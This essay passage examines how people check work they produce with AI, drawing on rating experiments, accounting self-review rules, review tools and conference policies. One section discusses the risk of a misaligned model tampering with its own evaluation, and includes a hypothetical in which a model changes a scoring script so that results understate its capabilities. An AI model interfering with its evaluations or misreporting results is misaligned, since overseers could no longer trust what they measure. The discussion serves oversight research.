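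This doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, since nobody swaps people's choices in ordinary rating work, and someone who says nothing may have noticed something. The participant's reason matched the response they had originally chosen for about a third of the swaps, and clearly matched the one swapped in for only 21%. Most of the other reasons were too vague to tell. The participants also may not have cared much which response was better. Their choices agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

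Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by randomly reversing some labels in a public set of ratings. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% wrong labels in a smaller model and about 33% in a larger one. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone may miss the shrinking gap.

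Reversing the 30% of labels where the two responses were closest left the reward model able to learn almost nothing, while reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart did much less damage. Raters are probably most likely to make mistakes on close comparisons. The experiment reversed these labels deliberately, though, and nobody knows how many labels raters get wrong because their preferences are unstable.

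### When Claude helped to debug its own evaluation

An AI co-author in safety research can affect the results in more ways than a rater can. The clearest published case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports how the company tested the model before release. Under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems.

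Anthropic acknowledges that this could let a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, influence the tools meant to measure it. The company didn't consider this risk significant for Opus 4.6. It thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with coherent and dangerous goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one.

Anthropic gave further reasons in a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, and that ambitious harm would be very difficult because the model had limited ability to reason in ways people can't follow and to carry out long, complex plans.

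In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought Anthropic had allowed too little time for testing. He also relayed the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. In a second post, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5.

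Anthropic's reasoning is also partly circular, because a clean result from Opus 4.6's evaluation would be less reassuring if the model had interfered with it. But the company had some other evidence. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model before its release, and METR used its own measurements in its later review. A separate team at Anthropic criticises the reports on each model's dangerous capabilities.

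The model could spoil an evaluation by accident, though both sides concentrate on whether it might have bad goals. Suppose some runs of a hacking test crash, and an engineer asks the model to get the analysis working by the evening. The model changes the script to skip runs that have no score. If the longest and most successful attacks tend to crash, the results will understate what the model can do. This is the tutoring error again, and Anthropic's reasons for confidence don't cover it because they all concern deliberate harm. Anthropic does warn that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is monitoring that risk and working on ways to reduce it.

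Time pressure is likely to get worse as agents do more of the work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its people work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, puts the figure at 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August. A researcher who spent half of an eight-hour day checking that much work would have about 77 minutes for each agent-workday. However, an agent-workday may not contain a full day's worth of useful results, and the figures cover all kinds of research.

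In October, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher safely, but for now many of the people who would judge whether the work is sound also help produce it.

### Which findings apply to co-authors

Participants in these experiments judged short items, nearly always with a known answer. Some used a model to work out the answer, but they didn't write a report or build an analysis with one. No published test of debate, sandwiching or AI critiques seems to have asked people to find errors in a longer piece of work they had made with a model.

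The growth of confidence during research probably does apply to co-authors. Recchia and colleagues' participants had only read GPT-4's answer before they started looking for evidence. A co-author has often built more work on the model's answer by the time they check it, and may want it to be right. But a researcher checking work in their own field knows much more about it than most of the freelancers knew about surgery, so they might recognise a wrong answer sooner.

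Knowledge that the model lacks should also help co-authors, as it seems to have helped people with the exam questions. The tutoring researcher knew when tutors gave the spring test, and even a better model wouldn't have that date unless somebody supplied it. But people answering an exam question can see exactly what they need to know. Nobody asked the researcher which pupils the script had deleted, so they had no reason to think of the test date.

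It is harder to say whether a debate would help. A judge in an experiment has no stake in either side, whereas the tutoring researcher would hear an objection to their own decision. Trouche and colleagues' participants were harsh on arguments they believed came from someone who disagreed with them, and a co-author might dismiss a good objection in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

Wu's result seems least likely to apply to important decisions. Participants chose between two short texts they had no reason to care about, while most researchers would notice if someone reversed the main conclusion of their study. The result might apply better to the many small choices people make during a long session with a model, such as accepting one version of a script over another.

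Showing evidence without a verdict may also work less well for co-authors. Jain and colleagues' raters saw quotations from web pages that the AI had found but not written. In joint research, the evidence is often a table or chart produced by the model's own code. The tutoring researcher compared evidence of this kind with the report, and the two matched because both left out the same pupils.

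## Ways to separate making from checking

Accountants call the problem of checking one's own work the self-review threat. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) defines it in the words of the profession's international ethics code. The threat is that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work that their current task relies on, whether it was their own or a colleague's at the same firm.

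For example, an accountant might set up a client's financial systems and later issue a report on how well they work. Technology built with the accountant's own knowledge or judgement can also create the threat. The tutoring script would probably count, since the model wrote it to the researcher's instructions.

As safeguards, the code suggests asking someone outside the team to review the work, using separate teams that report to different partners, or paying another firm to redo part of the work. A partner who has led an audit must wait two years before acting as its quality reviewer.

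If the audit client is a "public interest entity", such as a listed company, the firm must not provide any other service that might leave it auditing its own work, whatever safeguards it uses. It may still give advice on matters that come up during the audit. For other clients, the firm can judge whether a safeguard reduces the threat to an acceptable level. So the separation required depends partly on how many people rely on the result.

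These rules exist partly so that outsiders can trust the audit, which would be a good reason to separate the roles even if accountants were excellent at checking their own work. The rules are therefore not evidence that self-review misses more errors. Whether separating the roles helps people catch more errors in work they produced with an AI depends on how the roles are separated and what kind of failure the separation is meant to prevent.

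### An independent reviewer

Having someone else check the work addresses the co-producer's leniency toward it and their tendency to miss the same error twice. The best evidence is that participants in a study by Trouche and colleagues rejected many more of their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had written them. An outside check is better than a second look by the co-producer only if it catches more of the remaining errors, which may not be hard if the outsider understands the work.

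In the accounting code, ACCA requires reviewers to have the knowledge, skill and experience to judge the work, and enough authority to do so objectively. It warns against using reviewers who are close to the person under review or report to them. It also warns against two partners reviewing each other's audits, because each then has a reason to go easy on the other. Research groups in which colleagues swap AI-assisted reports for review could easily have this problem.

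Redoing part of the work can reveal things that reading it doesn't. The line in the tutoring script that drops incomplete records looks routine to a colleague reading it. But another colleague, given only the raw data and the research question, might write an analysis that includes 400 tutored pupils instead of the report's 310, and someone would have to explain the difference. The two analyses would agree if the second colleague also dropped the incomplete records, which is more likely if they ask the same model for a script.

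The main drawback is that this takes skilled people's time, which is already scarce at companies where AI writes most of the code. Redoing the work takes longer than reading it, though a group could redo only the result that matters most.

### A delay before the final check

Waiting before checking your own work is meant to make it less familiar. In Daneman and Stainton's experiment, a two-week wait removed students' disadvantage in proofreading their own essays. However, Burgoyne later had trouble finding any such disadvantage.

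However, people forget where ideas came from as well as how they were worded. After about a week, participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study claimed as their own most of the ideas that the chatbot had suggested and they had written up. A co-producer who waits two weeks might spot a misspelling more easily but no longer know why a line is in the script or who suggested it. Notes made during the work would help.

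The accountants' two-year wait is much longer and has a different purpose, which is to make people more objective about their earlier judgements. Nobody seems to have tested how long that takes. Even two weeks is a long delay when AI does much of the work. At the rate OpenAI reported for mid-August 2026, its agents would produce about 31 workdays of output per person in those ten working days.

### Acceptance criteria written in advance

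Before seeing any of the work, a person can also decide what the finished version must satisfy. This guards against standards that shift to fit whatever the model produces. The tutoring researcher could have written, "The report accounts for all 800 pupils." They could have done so without guessing what the script might do, then checked it at the end just by counting the pupils.

The evidence for writing criteria beforehand is indirect. Such criteria should be free of the model's influence, but the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study mostly left the AI's paragraph unedited even when they had their own to compare it with. Criteria probably help only if somebody checks the work against them and if they are specific enough for the work to fail, unlike "the analysis is sound", which almost any report could pass.

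People have to think about the criteria at the start, when they know least about the project, so they will fail to anticipate some problems and get some criteria wrong. They can reasonably change a criterion later if they record the change and the reason for it. Otherwise, the researcher could replace "all 800 pupils" with "all pupils with complete records" without noticing that this removes the protection the original criterion gave.

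### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step a person must complete before going on, designed to interrupt quick acceptance. Medicine and aviation use checklists this way. With AI, the user might have to address a question about the model's answer before accepting it. This targets automation bias, specifically in people who would have seen the problem if they had stopped to think.

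Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts with 214 people. Each person did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI had prepared a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had put an error into three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step and irrelevant steps), and each error carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any prompt their group received, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

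The "assumptions" prompt asked what the AI had assumed when it took a particular step. The "what if" prompt asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed or changed. One group got the first prompt, one got the second, one got both, and one got neither.

People who got the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who got the what-if prompt. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt, so this result doesn't show that either prompt is better than none. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted faulty work.

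The accuracy results, which also count correct judgements of error-free work, are harder to interpret. The order of the four groups reversed completely when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and for differences between participants.

| Rank by accuracy | Raw results | Adjusted results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (most accurate) | Assumptions | What if |
| 2 | Both | No prompt |
| 3 | No prompt | Both |
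| 4 (least accurate) | What if | Assumptions |

In the adjusted analysis, the odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. People also did better on tasks that contained errors, whereas in the raw results they did worse on them. Adjustments can change a ranking, but because everything reversed at once, the adjusted analysis may have counted wrong judgements as right. That would also explain why Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent. If this happened, the assumptions prompt did improve on no prompt. Otherwise, it may have done harm. The experiment needs a reanalysis before anyone relies on it.

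The participants also judged finished drafts they had not helped to write. A co-producer might answer the assumptions prompt better because they know more about the project. For example, deleting incomplete records assumes that pupils with missing scores are similar to the rest, and the tutoring researcher knew enough to see that this was false. But a co-producer might also have a justification ready for deleting the records.

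In the experiment, participants could choose from possible assumptions that a model wrote or write their own. A model that overlooks a problem when it writes a script may also leave that problem out of the choices, so it would be safer to have people write an answer before they see the model's.

The prompts take time and can be annoying. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues in which the prompts that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. People who face prompts at every step of a long session may start clicking through them, so the prompts are probably best saved for decisions that could change the result.

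### Records of what came from the model

A provenance record shows which parts of a piece of work came from the model, so people don't have to rely on their poor memory of which parts they wrote. HaLLMark, a tool that Hoque and colleagues presented in 2024, records a writer's exchanges with a language model and shows how they relate to the text. Thirteen creative writers tried it, and it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership. The study didn't test whether they found more errors, and a stronger sense of ownership could make people either more careful or more lenient.

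Kim and colleagues later traced the requirements in a plan back to the messages that led to them, which is closer to what a reviewer of the tutoring script would need. The coding tool Claude Code can add a line to a change that credits Claude as a co-author. A reviewer can see from that line that AI was involved, but not which decisions were the person's and which were the model's.

Such labels are also often missing. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) first found about 4.6 million proposed code changes that seemed to come from AI agents. They set aside 38% of them because nothing in the text or the account name confirmed that an agent was involved. Some of those may not have involved an agent, but a reviewer looking at one would have been just as unsure.

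Publishers disagree about how much AI use authors should have to disclose. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with writing, but still requires disclosure of AI use in the research itself, such as coding and analysis. STOC, the ACM's Symposium on Theory of Computing, requires disclosure of any substantive AI use in its 2027 papers but exempts minor editing. The ACM's distinction seems sensible for finding errors, because Zindulka and colleagues' participants misattributed ideas more often than wording, and the serious error in the tutoring study was in the code.

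A record is easy to keep but can take a long time to read, since the log of a long session can be longer than the report. A short list of the main decisions, noting who proposed each one and why the person accepted it, might be more useful than colouring every sentence to show who wrote it. Even a perfect record won't help a reviewer who trusts the model's decisions more than their own.

### A second AI as reviewer

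AI reviewers can help when there aren't enough independent people, because they are cheap and don't get tired of reading logs. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models tend to rate their own actions more favourably than identical actions attributed to others.

The worst way to have a model review work is to ask the one that wrote it, in the same conversation, whether it is right. Pasting the work into a new conversation largely avoids a model's bias toward its own work, even if the same model does the review, so starting a new conversation matters more for this bias than switching models. Telling a model who wrote the work makes little difference.

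A new conversation also removes the history that might persuade the reviewer. In the first conversation, the researcher objected to inventing data, which makes the deletion look like a good solution. But that conversation may also contain facts the reviewer needs, and the researcher should copy those over, as they would for a human reviewer.

A different model might still catch errors that the first tends to miss, although Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from three models helped slightly less than combining three reviews from one. The choice of model should depend mainly on how many relevant errors it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Anyone who uses the same model to review its own work should test it on work it has just produced. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was often much weaker on fixed examples from other sources, so testing on those would make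 the reviewer look better than it is.

AI products commonly review code they wrote themselves. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 AI-written code changes that had received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in about 84% of cases, and a different product reviewed it in about 18% (some had both). The data don't show how many of these reviews were too lenient or whether the reviewer started with a fresh context. Using the same product also doesn't necessarily mean using the same model, because two products can run on one model and one product can use several.

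AI reviewers can also find more errors when told what to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 research papers and asked two models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to check numbers and claims against the tables and figures. These were older open models, and current ones should do much better, as the best system in Litvak's similar test did. But asking for specific checks takes so little effort that it is worth doing with any model.

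The same models were poor at giving overall scores. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, including those that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 on average. A person who writes a report with an AI and asks only whether it is good could get similarly unhelpful reassurance. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes limiting AI in refereeing to factual checks such as correctness, which would leave people to judge whether the work is worth publishing.

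Someone still has to decide what to do about the errors an AI reviewer reports. If that person is the co-producer, they may dismiss a good objection because it concerns their own decision. A team could require them to answer each serious objection in writing and have a colleague read the answers. This takes much less of the colleague's time than a full review, but it doesn't catch errors the AI reviewer missed.

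### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Some checks need very little judgement once someone has set them up. A software test, for example, runs a piece of code and checks whether the result meets a stated condition. Whether the code passes doesn't depend on how much someone likes it or how hard they worked on it.

But someone has to choose the condition. Suppose the tutoring researcher tests whether the cleaned data contain any missing scores. The script passes because it has wrongly deleted every pupil with a missing score. If the researcher instead tests whether the cleaned data still contain 800 pupils, the script fails. The second test is no harder to write, but the researcher has to think of it.

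People who produce work with a model often ask it to write the tests as well. A model that has just written a script to remove incomplete records might well write a test that checks whether the script removed them. The test would then repeat any misunderstanding in the script. Someone could reduce this risk by writing the tests from the research question without seeing the script.

Machine-checked proofs offer a much stronger guarantee than ordinary tests, which try only some inputs, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI models write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The kind of sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts in October 2026 would stop a formal proof from passing, however convincing the surrounding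 text was.

The proof assistant can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers, and states the theorem as "the output is always in ascending order". The proof assistant would accept a valid proof of this for a useless program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The theorem also has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

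So a person has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but not necessarily the proof. That is usually a lot less to read. But if the person and a model wrote the formal statement together, the person may see the theorem they intended, much as Daneman and Stainton's students read "like" as "life". An outsider could translate the statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original wording, and the person could compare the two. Trying the statement on very simple cases, such as the program that returns an empty list, may also reveal what is missing.

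Writing a formal statement and proof takes effort, even with AI, and many important questions have no formal version. A proof assistant could confirm that a script correctly averages the data it keeps, but not that the pupils in that data are a fair sample.

### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a different worry, that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference is therefore trying out new rules for 2027. Authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and STOC publishes all submissions. It posted 1,665 papers, about twice as many as each of the previous two editions received.

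Each paper also needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author has to be visible and give the talk themselves, though AI can help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

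In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects STOC's video rule to check that at least one author understands the paper, and to make it less convenient to generate papers with a few prompts. He also worries that reviewers will judge authors by their English. If every submission had a 20-minute video, watching them all once would take about 555 hours.

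Understanding a paper and finding its errors are different abilities. An author who can't explain a proof is unlikely to notice a subtle gap in it, so the rule may keep out some people who couldn't oversee their own work. But people can fluently justify a mistake they haven't noticed. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants gave reasons for choices they had never made, and the tutoring researcher could have given a clear 20-minute talk on why the study excluded pupils with missing scores. An author could therefore explain the paper's argument well in a video and still have the blind spot that let the error through.

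Preparing a talk might still help people find errors, because they have to connect steps they had only skimmed. The instructions don't let authors use the video to correct an error in the paper, but an author who finds a fatal error can withdraw the paper by not uploading a video. If STOC asked authors why they withdrew, it could learn whether the rule catches errors in addition to measuring understanding.

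Questions would probably be a better test than a prepared talk. A reviewer could ask which assumption matters most, or what would happen if it were false. To measure error detection directly, the organisers could alter a few steps in a copy of each paper and ask its authors to find the changes. This would take more work, and authors might remember the original steps, but a poor result would be a clear warning that they may miss errors in their own work.

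STOC also treats checking for errors as a separate task. For 2026, it offered authors an optional AI check of their mathematics and didn't pass the results to the committee, so authors could use the check without worrying that reviewers would see what it found.

### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system.

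These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job candidates, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Writing a report or an analysis script with a general chatbot would usually fall outside Article 14, so the article is more useful here as an example of how lawmakers think about oversight than as a rule for most co-producers.

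Awareness alone probably won't help much, since warnings failed in experiments by Röttger and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Those experiments tested short warnings on people writing about political and social issues, so they don't rule out that longer training could help professionals. But meeting the awareness requirement with an on-screen notice would probably change very little.

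Feedback on real mistakes looks more promising, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they received feedback and were paid for correct answers. A company could occasionally slip known errors into the work its overseers check, then show them which ones they missed. It would also learn what share of the errors they catch, which it can't learn from a record of completed training. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that matter, and someone would have to make sure they were all removed afterwards.

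When a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't require an overseer who had no part in producing the output. ACCA lists automation bias among the biases accountants should be aware of, and suggests training and consulting others. But where many people rely on an audit, the accounting code requires more than awareness of the self-review problem, and the firm must choose between doing the work and auditing it.
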